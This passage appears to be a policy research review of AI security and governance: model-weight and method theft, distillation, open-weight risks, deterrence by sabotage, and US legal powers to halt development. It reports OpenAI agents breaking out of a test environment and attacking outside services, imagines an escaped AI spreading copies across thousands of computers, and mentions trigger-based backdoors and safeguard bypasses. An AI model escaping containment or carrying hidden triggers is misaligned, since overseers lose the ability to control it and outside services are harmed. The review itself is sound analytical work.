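IFP wants the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers to agree on guidelines for SL4 and SL5, and to build a cluster that meets them. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. Companies could move their most sensitive weights to the cluster in an emergency. It would also be a safer place to test models that might try to escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. IFP also wants the FBI, NSA and CIA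 to mislead spies who target the companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach SL5.

An NSA team could test each company's security by trying to steal a dummy weight file, then tell CAISI how far it got and how long it took. This would be more informative than the companies' descriptions of their own security.

### Theft of methods

Training methods are harder to guard than weights because they can take so little information to convey. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to training methods and other technical know-how. They warn that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

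A stolen method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can use it in every later model. If a company's private methods were two years ahead of the public ones, stealing them could immediately cut the breakout time of a thief with a hidden cluster to about an eighth of what it was, assuming the usual rate of algorithmic progress.

Nobody knows how often this kind of theft happens. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data center software. Prosecutors had accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. A researcher who remembers a method and describes it to a new employer leaves far less evidence. California, where many of the leading companies are based, also bars most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

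Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, and the experts they consulted worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely. Their main defense is compartmentalization, dividing up research so that each person knows only what they need. The first two of their five levels of compartmentalization cost little. The fourth adds strict rules on foreign travel, searches when staff leave work, and a duty to report relationships. At the fifth, some researchers might live on site. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also reveal one team's secrets to another.

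The experts mostly accepted that the highest security levels would disrupt research, because people who can't discuss their work find it harder to combine ideas. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified that disruption. A company in a race would see the disruption as a drawback, but a government trying to slow algorithmic progress might welcome it, at least outside safety research.

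### What secrecy law can reach

Barnett and Scher ask which legal precedents could help protect training methods. They mention classification, the Invention Secrecy Act and export controls, and all three leave large gaps.

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. This usually excludes a method that a company developed with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, treats a nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but courts might find that it violated the right to free speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled the question.

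The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. But an AI company can avoid them by keeping its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

Export controls apply more directly to private know-how. A company may need a license to send controlled technology abroad, or even to explain it to a foreign employee in the United States. However, the rules generally exempt published information, so they do least about publication, the most complete kind of leak. A January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of advanced closed models also exempted open-weight models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

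Secrecy laws cannot prevent a rival from discovering a method independently. CAISI could estimate how long secrecy delays rivals by asking companies, in confidence, when they found each of their major methods and when they first saw a competitor use it. Harsh secrecy rules would achieve little if the typical gap were three months, but could preserve most of a national lead if it were two years.

### Distillation

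Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything from the developer's servers. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves most of the expensive trial and error in reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, its developer pays for all hundred to get one successful attempt for training. Once that training has worked, the rival can buy a good answer for the price of one or a few attempts.

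Distillation takes little compute. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10¹⁰ tokens, and training a 100-billion-weight model on them takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about 11 days. This training run is below the threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval, so a halt that left existing models available to the public would also leave distillation possible. But a student model usually isn't much more capable than its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist.

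In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check its figures. If the figures are right, such accounts are hard to detect because they averaged under 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach.

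IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead, nearly doubling it. Researchers could get a better estimate by training two identical models with the same compute, only one of them on a stronger model's answers, and comparing their scores.

Developers can limit questions per account, block suspicious queries and hide the model's detailed reasoning. A distiller can respond by opening more accounts or moving to another company's model. IFP therefore wants companies to share warnings about distillation, with legal protection against antitrust claims, and CAISI to help set minimum safeguards. It also recommends tighter chip controls, which would limit distillers to smaller student models that gain less from a large teacher. None of these measures can stop distillation completely while the model is on sale, because distillers want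 the same answers that customers pay for.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Open release is the easiest route to track, because developers announce it, but the hardest to reverse. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so anyone who wanted to violate a halt could start with a very capable model. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that denying people access to what AI can teach them seems impossible at the moment. Safeguards break easily, and the United States can't control what other countries release.

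Companies and agencies that use Chinese open-weight models face a separate risk that the developer could have trained the model to misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. Running the model on American servers can keep customers' data away from the developer, but it doesn't remove this risk. One possible policy is to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

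That would reduce dependence on China, but it would not address Barnett and Scher's concern that anyone could run a dangerous model, because a terrorist can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

The case for openness is still substantial. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to an AI company, and a small business can adapt one cheaply. Independent researchers can inspect the internals of open models for hidden behavior. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology, and IFP lists such concentration of power among the risks of automated AI research. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models partly to help American ones become standard around the world.

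Supporters also argue that another release adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model. This is persuasive for an American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not for one much stronger than any model people can already download. A model can also become more dangerous after release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap post-training methods could let small teams make public models much more capable, so testing before release needs to allow for later improvements.

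One compromise would allow a release unless testing showed that it gave attackers significantly more help than existing open models. Most ordinary releases would pass. But the limit would rise every time a Chinese developer published a stronger model, so it could stay fixed only if China adopted the rule too.

### Security that hides too much

Barnett and Scher ask how secure AI projects should be, because the strongest security may not be the safest. Countries that hold back for fear of sabotage need to see what their rivals are doing, and security that keeps out thieves can also keep out the spies who would report that nothing alarming is happening.

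SL3 could be a reasonable compromise, since it should keep out criminals and terrorists while leaving the leading states' intelligence agencies able to break in. But an agency that can read a company's test results may also be able to copy its weights. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, so SL3 may not keep criminals out for long.

A project could instead protect some things more than others. It could keep its weights at SL5 while showing rivals how many chips it has, how large its training runs are and how its models score on dangerous tasks. Training methods are harder to keep secret under this approach, because an inspector who learns enough to judge how fast a project is advancing may also learn what methods it is using.

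Increasing security can itself cause alarm. If a leading American company moved its research into a guarded building with no outside connections, China might conclude that a secret military project had begun, as Flyorov did when American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Barnett and Scher suggest agreeing in advance to avoid the most threatening steps, such as putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines.

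The government could use a mock AI project to measure the tradeoff between preventing theft and letting rivals see how advanced a project is. An NSA team acting as the rival would try to steal the weights and estimate the project's progress at security levels SL3, SL4 and SL5. If the team could still estimate progress accurately at a level where it couldn't steal the weights, that level would be a good target. If it lost both abilities at the same level, a well-protected project could reassure its rivals only by letting them inspect it.

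## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that learned a rival was racing to build superintelligence could try to stop it without any agreement, by threatening to sabotage the project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could persuade both the United States and China to hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. The Threat of Sabotage scenario in Barnett and Scher's agenda is a version of this idea.

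### Four steps and seven conditions

The argument is that states would fear a rival that alone had superintelligence, because it might invent weapons they couldn't match, perhaps including some that neutralized their nuclear forces. They would have no reason to trust a promise of peaceful use, so they would want to disable the rival's project before it finished. If the rival's government expected this, it would hold back.

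In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the idea against seven conditions that a deterrent threat must meet. The table matches these conditions to the four steps of the argument.

| Step in the MAIM argument | Conditions it depends on |
|---|---|
| A state sees a rival's bid for dominance | The rival can't succeed without crossing a red line; others can monitor the line; they can communicate it clearly |
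| The state can disable the project | The rival believes in that ability |
| The state threatens to do so | The rival believes in its will to act |
| The rival holds back | The threatened cost exceeds the likely gain; the rival responds to costs and benefits |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states already have the motive and the means for sabotage. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers prepare to disrupt it. Frontier AI depends on data centers that are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, therefore presents MAIM as a forecast that countries will use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence.

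Abecassis asks why, in that case, nobody sees such threats or sabotage today, apart from export controls. The question has become harder to answer since he wrote. Leading American companies are openly trying to automate AI research, President Trump says he wants to win, and there is no public sign that fear of a Chinese attack is holding anyone back. But the forecast is mostly untested. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the most dangerous stage hasn't begun and that covert sabotage would stay secret. The United States may also have little to deter so far, since Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

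### A red line that others can see

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Today's AI-assisted research wouldn't count. Abecassis worries that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that if it proved faster, states could agree on an earlier red line.

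Gradual progress may be a bigger problem for deterrence than fast progress. If the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude kept rising month by month, a foreign government would struggle to tell when the company had crossed the threshold for sabotage. A developer could also advance in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

The line is also hard to monitor. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and a foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge this. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in, but he expects states to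 resist that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision about red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", but no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Talks between governments could make a vague line clearer over time, and an early, mild act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

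This reply works well against the demand for an exact threshold, but less well against the problem of monitoring. Everybody would notice a national blackout, so an attacker would only have to guess how Washington would respond. With a secret AI project, governments would also disagree about whether anything had happened. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts a clear red line first among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and few red lines are clearer than a nuclear explosion.

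### What earlier sabotage delayed

Barnett and Scher cite several cases of states sabotaging rivals' weapons programs. Two are well documented, and in both the delay was shorter or less important than the attackers hoped.

In 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most analysts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel. Abecassis says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration had internally estimated that the attack delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but skeptics pointed out that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. Iran replaced the broken machines, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

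During the Second World War, German scientists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and their main source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The first Allied raid, in November 1942, failed, and 41 people died. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed the plant's heavy-water equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the plant was working again within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943. The Germans then tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The attacks set back the German reactor, perhaps decisively, but did little to delay a bomb because Germany had given up on building one in time for the war.

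Each attack worked as well as it did because the program depended on one specialized plant. AI chips come from very few factories, but once a company has bought them, it can spread them over many sites. Abecassis also points out that a developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version and continue. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a cluster, a run that would have taken 289 days would take about 325. The attacker would have to destroy half the chips to double the length of the run.

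In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's AI projects. This slows both projects, but he hasn't come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and players can only guess how much damage an attack would do. A better test would use a purpose-built government data center, with one team attacking, another repairing the damage, and engineers recording how many days each attack delayed the work.

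### Whether leaders would act

A threat must also be believable. Barnett and Scher doubt that leaders would order aggressive sabotage, because destroying a data center would be a dramatic escalation and most past sabotage happened in wartime. American AI projects also belong to private companies, and their data centers may serve hospitals and banks as well as researchers.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage a rival's project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this once those governments understand the danger. They may, but the United Nations Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run isn't an armed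 attack. A government that struck first would have to convince its allies using secret evidence about a weapon that didn't exist yet.

Rendall and colleagues think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that seems harmless. But they think either country might risk war to prevent a decisive defeat, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This would be especially likely during an obvious intelligence explosion, with AI systems rapidly building better ones. Leaders might therefore be willing to act only when very little time remained.

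### Whether the rival would hold back

Even a believable threat may not be enough if the prize is large. Suppose superintelligence is worth G to a state, the project costs C, and sabotage stops it with probability p. If failure costs the state nothing more than the project, it expects to gain by trying whenever

(1 − p) × G > C

If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter a state that reasons this way. If successful sabotage also brings a punishment as large as the prize, the required success rate falls to about 50%. Abecassis therefore expects MAIM to shift from threats against the project itself to threats against the rest of the country, which are more likely to lead to war. A lower success rate might deter cautious leaders, but he warns that leaders who feared domination by a rival could take risks they would normally avoid.

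Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state may as well attempt the project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race, since protecting the project takes money and time, and ignoring repeated warnings reveals the state's intentions. Those benefits are real, but they arise after deterrence has failed to prevent the project.

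*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic about deterrence in general. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) begins with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons with probability π. Otherwise, the attacker suffers retaliation that costs D. If the strike also has an upfront cost I, it pays only when the prize is worth more than

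(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If π is 10%, D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must exceed 9,100 for an attack to be worthwhile. Doubling D raises this threshold to 18,100, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. In the model's AI race, however, a state that waits is still exposed to the same catastrophe if its rival builds the dangerous system. D therefore drops out of the calculation, and the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make states more careful.

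Sabotage could change this result if it could stop the rival, because a country that waited would no longer have to accept whatever the rival built. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds some room for cooperation in another model once it includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. Interviews and war games with American and Chinese officials could show which assumptions are closer to what the two governments believe.

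### Responding before the rival finishes

Barnett and Scher's condition for stability is that states must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than anyone can complete it:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Suppose agencies need 60 days to notice a forbidden training run, leaders need 14 days to decide what to do, and an attack needs 7 days to take effect, for a total of 81 days. That is fast enough to stop the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which needed 289 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years of better methods, the same cluster would need only 36 days, and the attack would take effect 45 days too late.

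The margin would be gone after about 15 months if better methods kept halving the requirement every eight months. A hidden cluster of about 36,000 chips would remove it immediately. Faster decisions wouldn't restore the margin, because detection alone would take 60 days, longer than the 36-day run. If the other two figures stayed the same, agencies would have to notice the run within 15 days.

The three response times are invented, but past cases might supply better ones. In 1962 President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba six days after seeing photographs of the Soviet missiles. Syria's secret reactor is a less reassuring example because detection took about six years. Construction started around 2001, Israel obtained photographs of the inside in March 2007, and Israeli jets destroyed the building that September.

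Intelligence agencies could compile how long each secret facility they eventually found had gone undetected, and use blind trials to time how long their analysts take to identify data centers. Exercises in which senior officials receive realistic, ambiguous reports about a rival's AI project would provide the best evidence of how officials would decide. Only the agencies and the military can measure how long their own attacks take and how long the damage lasts.

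Breakout time is uncertain as well. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists how much computing and research is needed to reach key capability thresholds as one of the unanswered technical questions that affect whether states strike first. AI companies could do much to answer this question. If some post-training of an existing model were enough to reach such a threshold, the breakout time could be too short for any of these responses.

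Researchers should report the full range of times, since an average can mislead. Suppose detection takes 30 days in half of cases and 90 days in the other half, and the rest of the response takes 21 days. Detection then averages 60 days and the whole response averages 81, which is shorter than a breakout time of 100 days. But the slower responses take 111 days, so the threat would fail half the time.

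### Repeated attacks and protected sites

A successful attack only delays an AI project, and each attack shows the victim what to fix. Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other. Suppose the first attack has an 80% chance of success and each later one has half the chance of the one before. No matter how many attacks there are, the expected number of successes stays below 1.6 (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 and so on). If each success delays the project by six months, the average total delay stays below ten months. Sabotage can hold back a project for decades only if attackers find new methods as fast as defenders block old ones. Government testers could attack the same practice site repeatedly, letting its defenders learn from each attack, to estimate whether attackers can keep up.

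The rival could also move its project somewhere safer. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and in 2025 the United States attacked it with some of its heaviest conventional bombs. Estimates of the resulting delay to Iran's program ranged from a few months to two years. The largest AI data centers would be much harder to bury because they produce so much heat, but burying smaller ones is feasible. A commercial data center in Norway already operates in a former mine, cooled with water from a fjord, and a 10,000-chip cluster needs only about 10 megawatts.

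Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A state that used such protections would slow its own research and give others strong evidence of bad intentions. But innocent developers also need to keep out thieves, so protection is an unreliable sign of a plan to dominate.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike first. The strategy isn't meant to slow AI development, so it doesn't address the danger that worries MIRI most. It also works against MAIM, which requires each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable.

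### The escalation ladder and nuclear war

MAIM's escalation ladder goes from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the bottom gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder measure is enough. Barnett and Scher suggest avoiding big jumps between steps, telling rivals which violations would lead to which responses, setting up emergency communication channels, and agreeing on ways to de-escalate.

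*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible, so that deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power.

Covert attacks are dangerous partly because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. This is true of the threat, but after an attack the victim still has to decide how to respond. If Russia secretly damaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government could mistake such a failure for an attack.

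Barnett and Scher suggest that states demonstrate in advance that their strikes would hit only data centers, not cities. That would help before a crisis, but some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and nobody on the ground can tell which an incoming missile has. If every crisis over a data center carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance across ten such crises would be about 18%.

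How often such crises happen depends largely on what leaders think superintelligence can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI won't make it safe to attack a nuclear power. Nobody can rehearse a perfect first strike, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks. If leaders on both sides believed Fearon, they would have much less reason to attack a rival's data centers, and the threat behind MAIM would be less credible. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that beliefs matter more than the facts, because fear of a disarming strike could be enough to lead a state to attack first.

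Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the risk of war is high but attribute it to the race itself. They say Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, clear warnings and limited sabotage are safer than leaving frightened governments to improvise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. MAIM also includes talks, transparency and verification, so the two approaches differ mainly in whether they begin with threats or reassurance.

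### From a standoff to an agreement

Barnett and Scher think a standoff could develop into an agreement because the same measures make both more stable. Each side could let the other see more, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting reconnaissance flights over its members' territory. The two sides could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If they did enough of this, they would nearly have an off switch, because each would be watching the other's AI work closely and would be able to stop it.

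Abecassis would start by moving the red line to something easier to see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Other governments could watch for these and disrupt them long before anyone automated AI research. But an earlier line would also delay useful AI. It would still need a believable penalty, and governments that won't fight over a data center running dangerous AI may be even less willing to fight over an empty factory.

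An agreement would still need to be backed by threats. When MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium in 2023, he wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. But under an agreement, governments would have settled in advance what counts as a violation, so an attack would be less likely to come as a surprise.

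### Accidents that threats don't prevent

MAIM restrains a state that others suspect of trying to dominate them. Barnett and Scher point out that the United States and China could convince each other that neither sought dominance and still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Even with good visibility into each other's AI work and long breakout times, they could lose control of a system that neither had tried to sabotage.

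Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a ban on fully automated AI research would also reduce the risk of losing control, because people would supervise such research least. The ban would address one important route to an accident, but not the one taken by the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Nobody saw that test as a bid for world domination, and no government had a reason to attack it beforehand. Sabotage could also cause an accident by damaging the systems a developer uses to monitor its models.

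Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to deter. A government can threaten to destroy a rival's data centers because the rival wants to keep them, but an escaped AI system with copies on thousands of computers might lose very little from such an attack.

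## Ordering a halt inside the United States

MIRI asks whether a president who decided to halt AI development tomorrow could do it. To stop a dangerous project inside the United States, the president would need legal authority, companies that complied, and a way to check that they had. A president could probably get the leading companies to withdraw their best models within days, since the Commerce Department made one company do so in June 2026. Stopping companies from training new models for their own use would be much harder, because no existing law clearly allows the government to do that.

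### The June 2026 withdrawals

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing framework and said that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs an export license.

The letter covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials acted after another American company reportedly warned them that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' full hacking ability. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations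 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic responded that the weaknesses were minor and that other models share them.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had released Fable 5 widely only that week, according to Newsday (2026).

On June 26, a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", including their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on June 30 that Commerce had lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear what had changed officials' minds. Other companies therefore still can't tell what would get a model withdrawn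 or restored.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit but is not known to have ordered it, and Altman called it "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The June letter worked quickly, but it only restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic's American staff could have kept training the next model, although losing their foreign colleagues would have slowed them down.

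### What each power covers

| Power | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign access to models, chips and know-how, including access by foreign staff in the United States | Weak basis for controlling remote use, and none for stopping purely domestic work |
| Defense Production Act | Private use of chips or data centers that the government needs for defense | Congress designed it to get things made |
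| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreign investors, customers and suppliers | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Government contracts | Conduct that agencies won't accept from a supplier | A company can give up the business |
| A new law | Whatever Congress specifies, including training | Free-speech challenges, and the time it takes to pass |

Commerce based its letter on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce doesn't have that power now.

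An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority. Export law exempts most Commerce Department decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger has to show that the department overstepped its powers or violated the Constitution. A court might also dismiss such a case once the controls end. A president could then use the same legal theory again without a court having ruled on it.

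The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put defense orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president would probably have trouble using it to take chips away from AI training, because the act limits control of the civilian market to scarce materials that defense needs and can't easily get otherwise. It would be odd to claim that defense needs chips in order to leave them idle. The act is more useful for gathering information. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

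The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 works faster. Once a president declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the government can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could cut a company off from foreign money and customers within hours, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas with its own funds. The act also exempts informational materials, which helped TikTok persuade a federal judge to block a ban on its app in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, which suggests that judges may read its general wording narrowly.

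Contracts give the government influence over companies that want its business. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes how a voluntary standard can become a condition of sale. Congress can write it into purchasing law, the White House can add it to procurement rules, or a single agency can favor bidders that follow it. Contractors then pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it can bind a model developer that never signed a government contract. This is a slow way to stop anything, and it has already been challenged in court. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, but a court temporarily blocked both actions.

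Courts could raise broader objections to any of these powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorized it. More recently, the Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic importance, and halting frontier AI would surely qualify. Open-weight models raise another problem because publishing weights might count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats that question as unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

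The Justice Department could do much of this legal work before an emergency. Its lawyers could take a specific order, such as one to stop every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP by midnight, decide which legal authority would best support it, and send Congress a list of the gaps in existing law.

### Whether the government now licenses models

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that after the action against Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as optional. His October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), adds that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Some critics on the right also see the program as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called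 it involuntary licensing in June.

A separate Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. That is probably true, but someone has to sue, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to accept a short delay instead. In practice, the government can now hold back a release by a company that wants to stay on good terms with it. This control comes too late for a halt because it applies only when a company wants to release a model it has already trained.

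### Promises and bills

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors may notice trouble sooner than officials would, but voluntary commitments don't give a president any new power to order a halt.

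Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to impose a halt directly. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that this list of traits would cover existing products. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would be closer to the concern of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Congress would still have to define which systems count as AI that builds better AI.

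The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill now before the U.S. Congress, would create an emergency power instead of a ban. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company sells access and earns at least $500 million a year from the technology. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that each day, so the government might also need a court order to make it comply.

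Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, will chair the House Democratic Caucus and wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill would authorize much less than a halt. The emergency power applies only once an incident has occurred, so the Secretary couldn't act on a worrying test result. The listed actions include stopping inference, ending users' access and shutting the system down, but not halting training. A company that trained a model without selling access to it would be exempt, and nobody could switch off copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

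### Who had to be told in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services. OpenAI announced this itself, and it may not have been required to tell any government.

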